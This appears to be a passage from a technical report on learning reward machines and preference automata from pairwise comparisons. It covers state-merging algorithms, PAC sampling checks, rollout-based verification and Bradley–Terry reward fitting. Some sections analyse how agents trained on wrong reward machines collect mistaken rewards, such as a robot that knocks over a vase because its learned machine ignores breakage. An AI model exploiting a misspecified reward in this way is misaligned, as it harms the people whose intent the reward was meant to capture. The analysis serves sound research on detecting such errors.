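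Three states have rank D, and they are kept separate because they lead to different futures. For example, pollinating the tulips next gives rank C if the robot has done nothing yet, but rank B if it has already visited the daisies.

Rahmani and colleagues give two reasons why a teacher might leave outcomes unranked. The outcomes may have no common basis for comparison, like the quality of an apple and a banana. Or a robot may have to act before it has learned the whole preference, for instance because it has lost contact with a server.

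Numerical rewards cannot express that B and C are incomparable, because different rewards would rank them and equal rewards would make them tie. Ties also support inferences that incomparability does not. If t ties with tt and tt ties with ttt, then t must tie with ttt. But if two words are both incomparable with a third, that does not determine how they compare with each other. Here, do and dt are both incomparable with t and tie with each other, but in another automaton two such words might be strictly ranked.

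A planner cannot directly maximise a partial order, so Rahmani and colleagues compare policies by the probability of finishing at each rank or above. In the garden, a policy can affect three such probabilities: those of reaching A, of reaching A or B, and of reaching A or C. They discard a policy only if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A cautious policy that usually pollinates only tulips and another that usually pollinates daisies and orchids can therefore both be kept, and standard multi-objective planners can find them.

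*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) shows how to build the preference automaton when the goals and their order are known. The method runs one DFA per goal in parallel and ranks each combined state by the best goals it satisfies. Rahmani and Fu's learner, by contrast, starts with neither the goals nor their order.

### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

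Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any preference automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed automaton in polynomial time by running each pair of words through it and comparing their ranks. To show that the problem is NP-hard, they translate the corresponding problem for DFAs, already known to be NP-complete, into comparisons.

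An instance of the DFA problem consists of words that must succeed, words that must fail and a size limit k. The translation adds a tie between every two successes, a tie between every two failures, and a preference for every success over every failure. For the a…ab machine with successes b and ab and failures ba and bb, this gives two ties and four preferences. The two problems then have the same answer:

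- If a DFA with k states separates the successes from the failures, one can give its accepting states a high rank and its rejecting states a low one. The result is a preference automaton with k states that fits every comparison.
- If a preference automaton with k states fits, the ties force all the successes into one rank and all the failures into another. Making the states of the successes' rank accepting, and all others rejecting, gives a DFA with k states.

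The translation takes polynomial time because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of words. It uses two ranks and no incomparable pairs, so the difficulty comes from finding the states and would remain even if the teacher could rank everything.

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest automaton for every sample. Rahmani and Fu therefore use a fast algorithm that finds the smallest automaton only when the sample is informative enough.

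### Grouping, ordering and merging

Their algorithm extends RPNI ("regular positive and negative inference"), which Oncina and García designed for learning DFAs from accepted and rejected words. It works as follows:

1. Put two words in the same group if a chain of ties links them. Each group is a rank.
2. Place one group above another if the teacher preferred some word in it to some word in the other, and add every ordering that follows by transitivity.
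3. Build the prefix tree of all the words. A node has a rank if its own word appears in the comparisons, and no rank if it is only the beginning of such a word.
4. Go through the nodes from the shortest word to the longest, alphabetically within each length. Try to merge each node with the states before it, taking those in the same order.
5. After each trial merge, remove any ambiguity. If one label now leads from a state to two different states, merge those two as well, and continue until every label leads to one place. If this ever puts two different ranks in the same state, undo the trial merge and try the next candidate. A node that cannot merge with any earlier state becomes a state of its own.

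Step 5 is the *folding* step of ordinary RPNI, as *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025) describes it. RPNI rejects a merge that would contradict a known verdict, while Rahmani and Fu reject one that would combine two ranks. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes evidence-driven state merging, a successor to RPNI that orders merges differently, as the state of the art for learning DFAs from fixed data. Rahmani and Fu keep a fixed order, which their proof of correctness relies on.

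Their worked example has two labels, a and b, and a true automaton with four states, which record whether the numbers of a's and b's so far are each even or odd. A word has rank "blue" if both numbers are even, "green" if both are odd and "orange" otherwise. Blue and green are both above orange but incomparable with each other. The ties in the sample put aa, bb and aabb in the blue group, a, aba, abb, baa and bbb in the orange group, and ba, abaa and abbb in the green group. The prefix tree has 15 nodes, and some of them, including the empty word and b, get no rank from the sample.

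The learner first tries to merge a with the empty word. Their ranks don't conflict, because a is orange and the empty word has no rank. But after the merge, the letter a would lead from the merged state to both node a and node aa, so folding would have to merge those two nodes as well. Since a is orange and aa is blue, the learner rejects the merge, and a becomes a separate state. Node b also becomes a separate state, because merging it with the empty word would force a and ba to merge, and merging it with a would force aa and ba to merge.

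The learner next considers aa and again tries to merge it with the empty word. The combined state takes the rank blue. The label b leads from it to both b and aab, which don't conflict, so the learner merges them. From there, b leads to both bb and aabb, which can also merge because both are blue. No ambiguity remains, and the learner accepts the merge of aa with the empty word.

After the remaining nodes, the 15 have become four states:

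| State | Rank | Words merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| both even | blue | empty word, aa, bb, aabb |
| a's odd, b's even | orange | a, abb |
| a's even, b's odd | orange | b, aab, aba, baa, bbb |
| both odd | green | ab, ba, abaa, abbb |

The two orange states stay separate because appending *a* to the word *a* gives a blue word, while appending *a* to *b* gives a green one. Rahmani and Fu's implementation recovered this automaton in an average of 0.074 seconds.

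The learner returns an automaton rather than the temporal logic formulas mentioned in the paper's title. Each rank corresponds to a goal, which is the set of words that end in a state of that rank. LTLf cannot express some of these goals, such as the even and odd counts in this example.

### What the learner assumes about missing comparisons

The grouping step resembles REMAP's unification, but REMAP sorts all its words, whereas Rahmani and Fu's learner has only the comparisons it is given. The learner treats two words as having different ranks unless a chain of ties links them, even if the teacher never compared them. It treats two groups as incomparable unless a chain of preferences orders them.

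The published steps imply, by this report's reading, that the answer "incomparable" has almost no effect on the algorithm. The answer adds two words to the prefix tree, but if the learner had received those words in other comparisons, it would have treated them as incomparable anyway. A missing tie does much more harm. In the garden, t and tt both have rank C. If no chain of ties links them, the learner gives them separate ranks, so it can never merge their states and must return an automaton that makes a distinction Bob does not.

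The learner can also make the opposite error. If the sample lacks the comparison needed to expose a wrong merge, the learner accepts the merge and never reverses it, so the final automaton has one state where there should be two.

### When the result is exact

Rahmani and Fu call a sample *characteristic* if it rules out both kinds of error. Their definition starts from the shortest word that reaches each state of the smallest correct automaton, with ties for length broken alphabetically. In the even-odd example, these are the empty word, a, b and ab. Extending each by one label gives a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aba and abb. These eight words and the empty word form the *nucleus*, which covers every transition. A sample is characteristic if it meets four conditions:

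1. Every word in the nucleus is a word in the sample or the beginning of one.
2. Whenever a shortest word w and a nucleus word u lead to different states, the sample contains wy and uy for some suffix y, and its comparisons show that one of these is better or that they are incomparable.
3. For every state, some word in the sample ends there.
4. For any two words in the sample, the comparisons establish a tie if the words are truly equal and a preference if one is truly better. If they are truly incomparable, nothing in the sample implies a tie or a preference.

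The comparisons in conditions 2 and 4 can be direct or implied. Implied comparisons come from chaining ties, chaining preferences, and replacing a word with one it ties with.

Condition 1 gives the learner every transition. Condition 3 ensures that every state receives a rank, and condition 4 ensures that the groups match the true ranks and are in the right order. When the learner reaches a shortest word for a state it has not yet found, condition 2 provides, for each earlier state, a suffix that leads to different ranks from the word and from that state. Merging the two would also merge everything reached along the suffix, including the two different ranks at the end, so the learner rejects every merge and adds a state.

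If a nucleus word instead leads to a state that the learner has already found, the right merge never causes a conflict. Adding the same continuation to the nucleus word and to the word that represents that state gives two words with the same true rank, and condition 4 puts such words in the same group. Condition 2 again rules out the wrong merges. The learner therefore ends with the smallest automaton that encodes the teacher's preferences.

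The running time is at most proportional to m³|Σ|² + |S|³, where m is the combined length of all the words, |Σ| is the number of labels and |S| is the number of comparisons. This is consistent with the hardness result, which covers every possible sample. A sparse or awkward sample may fit many automata, and finding the smallest can require an enormous search. The learner does not need this search when the sample is characteristic, because such a sample has enough evidence to determine the right merge at each step. Rahmani and Fu conclude that the decision problem can be solved in polynomial time for samples known to be characteristic, by running the algorithm and counting the states.

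Checking whether a sample is characteristic requires knowing the target automaton. The algorithm also returns an answer when the sample is not characteristic, and nothing in that answer shows whether it is correct. But a characteristic sample can be small. For the garden, the nucleus has 19 words, and condition 2 covers 80 pairs of words by this report's count. A teacher who knew the automaton could choose a few suffixes to separate these pairs, whereas a random sample would include suitable words only by luck.

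### Tests on the garden

Rahmani and Fu tested how often random samples were good enough to recover the garden automaton. They built each word by repeatedly adding t, d or o or stopping, each with probability one quarter, so the average word had three labels. They generated ten samples for each of eight sizes, from 50 to 700 words. In one experiment they compared each word with a third of the words in its sample, and in the other with half. The table shows how many samples of each size were characteristic and how many gave the correct automaton, with the time in seconds.

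| Words | Characteristic (third) | Correct (third) | Time (third) | Characteristic (half) | Correct (half) | Time (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 0.55 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 7 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 10.3 | 9 | 9 | 15.8 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 18.6 | 9 | 9 | 25.2 |
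| 700 | 8 | 9 | 29.3 | 10 | 10 | 40.4 |

When each word was compared with a third of the others, the learner needed 700 words, and so at least 80,000 comparisons, to find the correct automaton in nine out of ten samples. It needed only 200 words when each was compared with half of the others. Rahmani and Fu take this as proof that more comparisons per word make a sample more likely to be characteristic. The difference between the two experiments is large enough to support their conclusion, but smaller differences mean little with only ten samples for each number of words. When each word was compared with half of the others, for example, the number of correct automata fell from nine to seven between 200 and 300 words, then rose to ten.

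Samples of different sizes failed for different reasons. Eight of the ten 50-word samples lacked some transition, while all ten 100-word samples lacked a comparison needed to separate two states. Three of the 100-word samples still gave the correct automaton, so the four conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

In the experiment that compared each word with a third of the others, every uncharacteristic sample of 300 or more words violated only condition 4, on how the sampled words relate to one another. Adding more words may not fix this, because each new word also has to be linked to the others of its rank. Rank C is probably a weak spot, because its only words are t, tt, ttt and so on, each a quarter as likely as the one before. By this report's estimate, a sample of 300 different words includes only about four from rank C. When each word is compared with only a third of the others,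 one of those four can easily end up not being compared with any of the other three, and the learner then gives it a rank of its own. Comparing each word with half of the others makes this less likely.

Computing time was not an obstacle for this automaton, which has only six states and three labels, but Rahmani and Fu did not test larger ones. Increasing the number of words from 50 to 700 multiplied the time by about 600 in the experiment with a third and about 860 in the one with half, so it grew faster than the square of the number of words but slower than the cube.

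They simulated all the comparisons by running the words through the true automaton, so the answers contained no errors. Real answers would be a harder test because, as in REMAP, a single mistaken tie joins two whole groups, and a slight preference between two words of the same rank splits the rank. If Bob always preferred fewer visits to the tulips, whatever the count, no finite automaton could represent his ranking.

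The learner is also passive, so it cannot query comparisons missing from its sample. In the larger samples, one well-chosen query about two rank C words might have been enough to correct the result. When new comparisons arrive, the learner has to restart from the prefix tree, because a new preference can show that an earlier merge was wrong, and a new tie can join two ranks and so allow merges that were previously rejected.

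## Checking a proposed automaton by sampling and agent rollouts

The state-merging learner returns its automaton without testing it. REMAP and QUINTIC stop only when a teacher accepts their proposal in an equivalence query. A program that holds the true machine can easily check the proposal against it, but a person has no such machine and cannot check the infinitely many words on which the proposal might be wrong. Roy and Huang avoid equivalence queries because they don't expect a non-expert to know whether a formula captures exactly the intended meaning.

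A person can still judge some words or pairs of words, so in practice a finite test replaces the equivalence query. The errors it can detect depend on the source of the words, which may be a random generator, an agent trained on the proposed machine, or a search for behaviour that the teacher would like better.

### Random words

In the sampling version of REMAP, the teacher draws words from a fixed distribution and checks the hypothesis's output for each. The first wrong output gives a counterexample, and if there is none, the teacher accepts. The learner can then stop with a wrong machine, so Hsiung and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) identification. With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine gives the wrong output for at most a share ε of words, weighted by how often the distribution produces them. For this to hold, the teacher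 must draw at least

m = (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

words at the k-th check, rounded up.

The proof considers a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share ε of words. A single random word fails to expose the error with probability less than 1 − ε. All m words fail with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Substituting the formula for m gives d/2ᵏ, so the first check accepts such a hypothesis with probability at most d/2, the second with at most d/4, and so on. These probabilities add up to no more than d, however many checks the learner needs. The formula includes the term k ln 2 because the number of checks isn't known in advance.

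With ε = d = 0.05, the first check needs 20 × (3.00 + 0.69) words, or 74 after rounding up, and the tenth needs 199. Each further check adds about 14 words, and ten checks need 1,366 in total. Halving ε doubles these numbers, and dividing d by ten adds only 46 words per check. Hsiung and colleagues show that the total sample over a run grows with the square of the combined number of states and possible outputs.

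They also claim in their proof that the error never rises from one hypothesis to the next, which isn't always true. In an example made up for this report, the possible outputs are 0 to 3 and the true outputs of two groups are 1 and 2. The solver may first choose 0 and 2, learn that the first output should be 1, and then choose 1 and 3, which makes the second group wrong instead. The guarantee still holds because the sum of probabilities doesn't depend on this claim.

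For a human teacher, the greater difficulty is that the check requires judgements of single words, which are less reliable than comparisons in the studies that Shah and colleagues cite. The check could use comparisons instead, a variant that is also this report's own. The teacher would draw random pairs, and the hypothesis would fail if it predicted a different answer from the teacher's on any of them. The same proof applies, with ε as the share of pairs that the machine ranks wrongly, so 74 pairs are enough for the first check. Acceptance would then mean only that the machine orders most pairs correctly, and its outputs could still be wrong.

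### REMAP's sampling tests

Hsiung and colleagues generate each word by adding uniformly chosen labels and stopping after each one with probability 0.2, so word lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of five. With two labels, 74 draws contain about 47 different words, by this report's calculation. L* needed fourteen outputs to learn the a…ab machine, so one such check requires more judgements than learning the machine did.

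On the office and crafting tasks, a run counted as a success if the learned machine agreed with the true one on every word of a test set. This set held about 36,000 words for the eight smaller tasks and between 1.4 million and 24.6 million for the other six. Some of the words were random. The rest followed transitions that the benchmark's designers had written out, so that the test covered the intended routes to the goal.

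The paper plots the percentage of successful runs rising towards 100% but does not list the values. For the six larger crafting tasks, it also plots the progress of individual runs in which the teacher sampled between 25 and 500 words per check.

Hsiung and colleagues also measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses by training on the learned machine instead of the true one. They trained agents on both machines, for 200,000 steps on office tasks and 2 million on crafting tasks, and compared the average reward per step in the second half of training. Regret fell to zero as the number of samples grew. It is unclear from the description whether they used the true machine or the learned one to calculate the reward of the agent trained on the learned machine. The comparison is fair only if they used the true machine, since a learned machine that gives reward too easily would make its own agent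 look successful.

Random words suited these tasks, but they do not suit the following example, which is this report's own. An agent must visit three places in the order c, b, a, b, c, a, and it receives a reward of 1 for completing the sixth visit. There are four labels, one for each place and one for being anywhere else. REMAP's first table holds only the empty word and the four one-label words. All five have output 0, so the teacher calls them equal and the learner proposes a machine with a single state. If the solver sets that state's output to 0, the proposed machine never gives a reward.

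A random word refutes this machine only if it ends exactly when the sixth visit is complete. It reaches each required label with probability 5/8, continues after each of the first five with probability 4/5, and stops after the last with probability 1/5. The product, (5/8)⁶ × (4/5)⁵ × 1/5, is 1/256. The probability that all 74 words of the first check miss the error is therefore (255/256)⁷⁴, or about 75%, and in that case the teacher accepts a machine that makes the task pointless.

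This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an error of 0.4% is well within the permitted 5%. Lowering ε to 1/256 would make the machine fail almost every time, but the first check would then need 945 words.

Drawing labels uniformly also works poorly when there are many propositions. In the office grid, only nine of the 256 labels can occur, so a uniformly drawn label has a 3.5% chance of being one of them. By this report's calculation, about one random word in 4,900 has at least two labels and contains only labels that can occur. A machine could therefore be wrong about every real trajectory of two or more steps and still meet the 5% standard. Drawing words from the environment avoids this problem.

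### An agent as the teacher

A *rollout* is a trajectory produced by running a policy in the environment. Two systems use the rewards observed in rollouts to answer the queries of L*.

*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced AFRAI-RL, in which the agent trains on the current hypothesis. The algorithm compares the rewards from the environment with those the hypothesis predicts, and the first difference gives a counterexample. If no difference appears, training continues, so the algorithm never has to accept the machine as correct.

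The agent also answers the membership queries, which check whether the environment gives a particular sequence of rewards for a particular sequence of labels. For each query, the algorithm gives the agent a temporary reward machine that outputs 1 whenever the agent produces the next label in the sequence. If 500 episodes pass without a result, the algorithm records "no", and it changes the answer if the sequence appears later.

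Xu and colleagues prove that AFRAI-RL almost surely learns a machine that is right on every label sequence the environment can produce within an episode, provided that episodes last at least

2^(|M|+1) × (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of machine states. Their office map has 108 squares. If each is one state and the machine has five, the formula requires about 4 × 10³³ steps, while the episodes in their experiments lasted between 200 and 800. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the method worked without it. It reached an optimal policy on the three office tasks after about 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0 million training steps. An earlier solver-based method managed only the last of these, in about 4.5 million steps. On two crafting tasks, which required five steps in order, AFRAI-RL needed fewer than 200,000 training steps.

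*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) combines L* with an agent in a similar way. To answer an equivalence query, the algorithm searches the stored trajectories for a counterexample and, if there is none, explores until it finds one. Gaon and Brafman prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if the underlying algorithm does and every action keeps some minimum probability in every state. The minimum probability ensures that every possible finite trajectory eventually occurs, though perhaps not soon.

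Their experiments show how much the delay matters. On a bandit task in which rewards depend on the last few choices, the agent can produce any word at will, and L* learned well. In the other task, a robot cleans stains and picks fruit on a 5 × 5 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction only 60% of the time. Even a perfectly planned attempt at ten particular moves succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

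When the robot had to clean both stains before picking fruit, the L* variant made little progress in 25 million steps. The implementation recorded a queried word as unrewarded after a limited number of failed attempts to produce it, so L* could receive false answers. It learned large automata that fitted one map. It did better with a short pattern, in which the robot had to pick fruit immediately after moving right twice. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) also describes this use of L* as sample-inefficient.

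### What changes when a person answers

A person can do the equivalence check by judging pairs of rollouts. The agent trains on the hypothesis, which is also used to predict which of two trajectories is better. If the person disagrees with the prediction, the pair is a counterexample. Because the trajectories come from rollouts, the person never has to judge an impossible situation, such as a robot being at the coffee machine and at a desk at the same time.

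The two-state machine that both L* and REMAP first proposed for the a…ab task would fail quickly. It gives a reward for b and another at the end of bab, so an agent trained on it learns to deliver coffee more than once if the environment lets it continue. Under class comparison, the machine predicts a tie between b and bab, but the person prefers b. Under total reward, it predicts that bab is better, but the person calls them equal. Training an agent on a hypothesis is a good way to find mistaken rewards, because the agent learns to collect them.

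Rolling out an agent trained on the hypothesis is a poor way to find rewards that the hypothesis omits. An agent trained on the machine that never gives a reward has no incentive to make the six visits, so it would complete them only by accident.

Comparisons also carry much less information than observed rewards. In AFRAI-RL's easiest office task, the algorithm trained for 0.2 million steps, or about 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, and could check the hypothesis at every step. A person who compared the same episodes two at a time would give 500 answers, most of which would probably match the hypothesis's predictions. An observed reward also shows the step at which the hypothesis went wrong, while a comparison shows only that the hypothesis is wrong about at least one of two long words.

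REMAP can still learn despite this vagueness. The argument is this report's own and assumes a person who compares by class without error. The learner adds both words of the mispredicted pair, with all their prefixes, to its table. All the machines that fitted the old table had the same diagram and the same order of outputs, so they all made the same wrong prediction about the pair, and the person's answer rules them all out. By REMAP's minimality proof, the next hypothesis therefore has more states, though never more than the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states, n − 1 mispredicted pairs are enough. The solver still has to guess the output numbers because the person never names them.

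The number of counterexamples is thus small, but finding them may take many comparisons that yield none. Roy and Huang's method needs fewer comparisons because it asks only about traces that separate two candidates. It then tests the remaining formula on fresh traces, with a PAC guarantee of the same kind as REMAP's. A single final check needs fewer traces than a series because d doesn't have to be split among several checks. For ε = d = 0.05, the calculation above gives 60 traces. Roy and Huang note that passing does not prove the formula equivalent to the target, but the test is still useful when the learner has compared only some of the candidates or searched too small a class of formulas.

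### Searching for behaviour the teacher prefers

An agent trained on a wrong reward machine tends to stay where that machine gives reward. PALS, the extension of L* by Fishell and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search to look beyond the current policy for behaviour that its preference oracle ranks higher. This search explores possible sequences of moves as a tree and concentrates on the branches that have turned out well so far.

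Fishell and colleagues demonstrate PALS on Taxi, a game in which a taxi on a small grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They also compare it with Q-learning and with tree search alone on other games, and sketch a proof that the learned policy is optimal under modest assumptions about the game. The abstract in the conference listing reports neither Taxi scores nor the number of oracle queries, so we cannot tell from it whether this check needs more or fewer queries than sampling.

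The search has to be selective. In Taxi, for example, the six actions allow about 13 billion sequences of 13 moves. A tree search tries a small fraction of them, and it can miss a good route whose early moves look unpromising. The six-visit task would be hard in this way if the oracle gave no credit for completing only some of the visits.

The oracle in PALS can also change, because the safety layer corrects it. After a correction, the audit has to be run again even if it found nothing before, because a departure from the policy that was worse under the old preferences may be better under the new ones.

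Even an exhaustive search of this kind shows only that no available behaviour is better than the current policy, which is less than an equivalence query would establish. A reward machine can pass the corresponding test and still rank two bad trajectories in the wrong order, or assign too much reward to something that is impossible in the current environment. These errors are harmless if the agent keeps the same policy in the same environment, but not if someone wants to reuse the machine elsewhere.

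### Wrong machines that pass

Suppose the coffee robot earns 1 for a delivery, but nothing if it has broken a decoration on the way. A learner proposes a machine that ignores decorations. The best route happens to avoid them, so a trained agent never breaks one, and every comparison between its rollouts agrees with the proposed machine. A search for better behaviour doesn't reveal the error either, because breaking a decoration never increases the reward.

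Random words are more effective here. With four equally likely labels (coffee, office, broken decoration and nothing), the hypothesis is wrong on about 3.5% of words drawn by REMAP's rule. A sample of 74 words has about a 93% chance of including at least one that the hypothesis gets wrong, even though the error rate is within the 5% standard. The table compares this machine with the two earlier ones. All the figures are this report's own.

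| Wrong machine | 74 random words | Rollouts of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Pays again for later deliveries | Almost certain to expose it | Expose it if the episode continues, since the agent delivers again |
| Never pays for the six visits | Miss it about 75% of the time | Expose it only if the agent completes the route by accident |
| Ignores broken decorations | Miss it about 7% of the time | Miss it while the agent's route avoids decorations |

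The robot's owner now moves a vase into the corridor, onto the shortest route. An agent retrained on the accepted machine knocks the vase over in every episode and collects full reward for each delivery. The machine hasn't changed, but the earlier rollouts contained no trajectories in which the robot knocks over a vase.

Training alone can cause such a shift. One random word in 256 follows the six-visit route, but a competent agent completes it in every episode. An error that is rare under the test distribution can therefore affect every episode. If a policy produces each word at most r times as often as the test distribution did, the error under the policy is at most rε. With ε = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% at r = 20, so it guarantees nothing when r is 20 or more.

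Rollouts from training don't remove the problem, because they come from policies that the learner has since replaced. They also tend to become more alike. Gaon and Brafman found that once Q-learning has obtained a reward, it reinforces the actions along that trajectory and tends to repeat them. They conclude that an agent has to explore different histories, as well as different actions in each state, and suggest that it sometimes act randomly for a whole episode.

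A teacher can combine the two sources by drawing half of each check from random words and half from fresh rollouts of an agent trained on the proposed machine. If the error on the mixture is at most ε, the error on either half is at most 2ε. Keeping both below 5% therefore requires ε = 0.025, which raises the first check from 74 words to 148. The random words are likely to expose the machine that ignores decorations, and the rollouts are likely to expose one that rewards repeated deliveries. The machine that never gives reward can still pass. If the rollouts never complete the route, it passes with a probability of about 75%, because the random half again contains only 74 words.

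## Fitting structure and reward values to a preference likelihood

The learners described so far treat each answer as a hard constraint. A probabilistic learner instead looks for the machine that makes the full set of answers most likely, so no single answer can rule a machine out. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to total reward. Developers of language models train reward models this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which a neural network gives each response a single score.

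Fitting a reward machine means finding its transitions and its rewards. Finding the transitions is much harder because it requires searching a huge discrete set. Once the transitions are fixed, finding the rewards is a routine statistical calculation.

### Rewards for a known automaton

Suppose the learner knows where every transition of a reward machine leads but none of the rewards. Let n(w) be a vector with one entry for each pair of state and label, which counts how often the word w uses that transition. Let r be the vector of the corresponding rewards. Every use of a transition pays its reward once, so the undiscounted total is

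V(w) = n(w) · r.

The lead of u over w is then d · r, where d = n(u) − n(w), and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(u preferred to w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d · r)).

This is logistic regression without an intercept, with the count differences as inputs and the rewards as coefficients. Discounting changes only the counts, because a transition used at step k adds a power of γ to its count instead of 1.

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) analyse the general form of this model in *Dueling RL*. They assume that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of known features, which may depend on the trajectory's whole history. Transition counts are one such set of features.

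The following example is this report's own. A coffee robot has a machine with two states, "empty-handed" and "carrying". The label c means that the robot is at the coffee machine, and o that it is at the office. Reading c always leads to "carrying" and reading o always leads to "empty-handed", which gives four transitions:

| Word | Fetch (c, empty-handed) | Idle visit (o, empty-handed) | Refill (c, carrying) | Deliver (o, carrying) |
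|---|---|---|---|---|
| co | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| oc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cc | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A teacher compares each pair of words ten times and is not always consistent:

| Comparison | Lead of the first word | First word preferred | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| co and oc | deliver − idle visit | 8 of 10 | 0.84 |
| co and cc | deliver − refill | 9 of 10 | 0.86 |
| oc and cc | idle visit − refill | 5 of 10 | 0.54 |

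Fitted separately, the first row would give a lead of ln(8/2) = 1.39 and the second a lead of ln(9/1) = 2.20. The third lead would then be 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which predicts that the teacher prefers oc to cc about 69% of the time, but the teacher did so only half the time. The most likely rewards are a compromise, with leads of 1.66, 1.82 and 0.16.

A computer can find this compromise reliably because the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards. To see why, let d be the winner's counts minus the loser's and let z = d · r. The answer contributes −ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to the log-likelihood. If p is the probability that the model gives to the answer, the second derivative of this term with respect to z is −p(1 − p). When the rewards move in a direction v, the second derivative is therefore

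−p(1 − p)(d · v)²,

which is never positive. A sum of concave terms is concave, so there are no false peaks where a hill-climbing method could get stuck.

There may still be no single best reward vector. If some vector ranks the winner first in every comparison, doubling it makes the observed preferences more likely, so the fitted rewards grow without limit. Pacchiano and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the vector's squared length, which makes the objective strictly concave and the solution unique. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) limits the vector's length instead.

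### Reward changes that comparisons cannot detect

A change v in the rewards does not affect the likelihood if d · v = 0 for every pair the teacher compared. In the coffee example, the machine has four rewards, but the comparisons determine only two numbers.

Adding the same constant to every reward is one undetectable change, since all three words have the same length. Zhu and colleagues remove this kind of ambiguity by adopting the convention that the parameters sum to zero. This choice is harmless if every episode has the same length. But if the agent can end an episode early, a positive constant encourages it to prolong the episode and a negative one encourages it to end it sooner.

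The other undetectable change is to the reward for fetching. Each word contains exactly one fetch, so this reward could be 5 or −5 without affecting any prediction. With the reward for a refill set to 0, a delivery is worth 1.82 and an idle visit 0.16. If the reward for fetching is also 0, an agent in a four-step episode gets 3.64 by making two deliveries and 0.64 by staying at the office. If it is −5, the two deliveries total −6.36, so the agent never leaves the office. Comparing co with oo would resolve this, since only co contains a fetch.

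*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function remain undetectable even with unlimited data. It studies rewards that depend only on the current step, with discounting, but the results also apply to a reward machine if the state includes the machine's state.

| What the teacher compares | Changes that remain undetectable |
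|---|---|
| Fragments of trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories from the start, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for unreachable steps, and potential shaping |
| Whole trajectories from the start, without noise | The same, multiplication by a positive number, and possibly others |

*Potential shaping* assigns every state a number, its potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one. These additions cancel along a trajectory, except at its two ends. Skalse and colleagues require all initial states to have the same potential, so that every return changes by the same amount.

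In the coffee machine without discounting, giving "carrying" a potential of 1 adds 1 to the reward for fetching and subtracts 1 from the reward for delivering. If every episode ended with the robot empty-handed, comparisons could not show whether the task rewards fetching or delivering, and the best policy would be the same either way. The words oc and cc end with the robot carrying coffee, so comparing either of them with co detects this change.

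The table also implies that noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones. Without noise, a teacher prefers co to oc every time, whether the lead is 1.66 or twice that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, doubling the lead raises the predicted share of answers for co from 84% to about 96%, so the frequencies determine the scale of the rewards if the noise has exactly the assumed form and a known strength. If the strength is unknown, a careful teacher with small rewards can produce the same answer frequencies as a careless one with large rewards.

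The relative sizes of rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a safe route earns 1, while a risky one is equally likely to earn 0 or a larger reward. The three outcomes rank the same whether the larger reward is 1.5 or 3, but the risky route is the better choice only if it is 3. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons can be insufficient for finding the best policy in a stochastic environment.

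With limited data, some rewards are detectable in principle but poorly determined. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error depends on how much the compared features differ, so it is weak for features that rarely differ between the two options. They construct a four-action problem in which an agent that trusts the most likely rewards loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. If the agent instead assumes the worst rewards compatible with the data, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. They also suggest asking about pairs whose feature difference earlier questions covered poorly, which in the coffee example would favour comparing co with oo.

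### Comparing machines of different sizes

When the diagram is also unknown, the learner can fit the rewards for each candidate diagram and compare the likelihoods. A larger machine can always fit at least as well as a smaller one, so the score needs a penalty for size or a prior that favours simple machines.

The coffee data show how much can depend on the penalty. A one-state machine always gives a label the same reward, regardless of what came before. It therefore gives co and oc equal totals and predicts an even split, but the teacher preferred co eight times out of ten. By this report's own calculation, the best log-likelihood is −19.1 for the one-state machine and −15.3 for the two-state machine, so the teacher's answers are about 45 times as likely under the two-state machine. No machine can fit better than that under the Bradley–Terry model, because the two-state machine can already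 give the three words any relative values.

The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of answers for each parameter, which is 1.7 with 30 answers. The comparisons determine one number in the smaller machine and two in the two-state machine, so the two-state machine scores 2.1 higher. Its lead falls to 0.4 if every reward counts as a parameter, including those the data cannot determine. A prior that gives equal weight to each of the 16 possible transition tables with two states and two labels subtracts another 2.8, which puts the smaller machine ahead under either parameter count. With 90 answers in the same proportions, the two-state machine scores higher under both parameter counts, with or without the prior.

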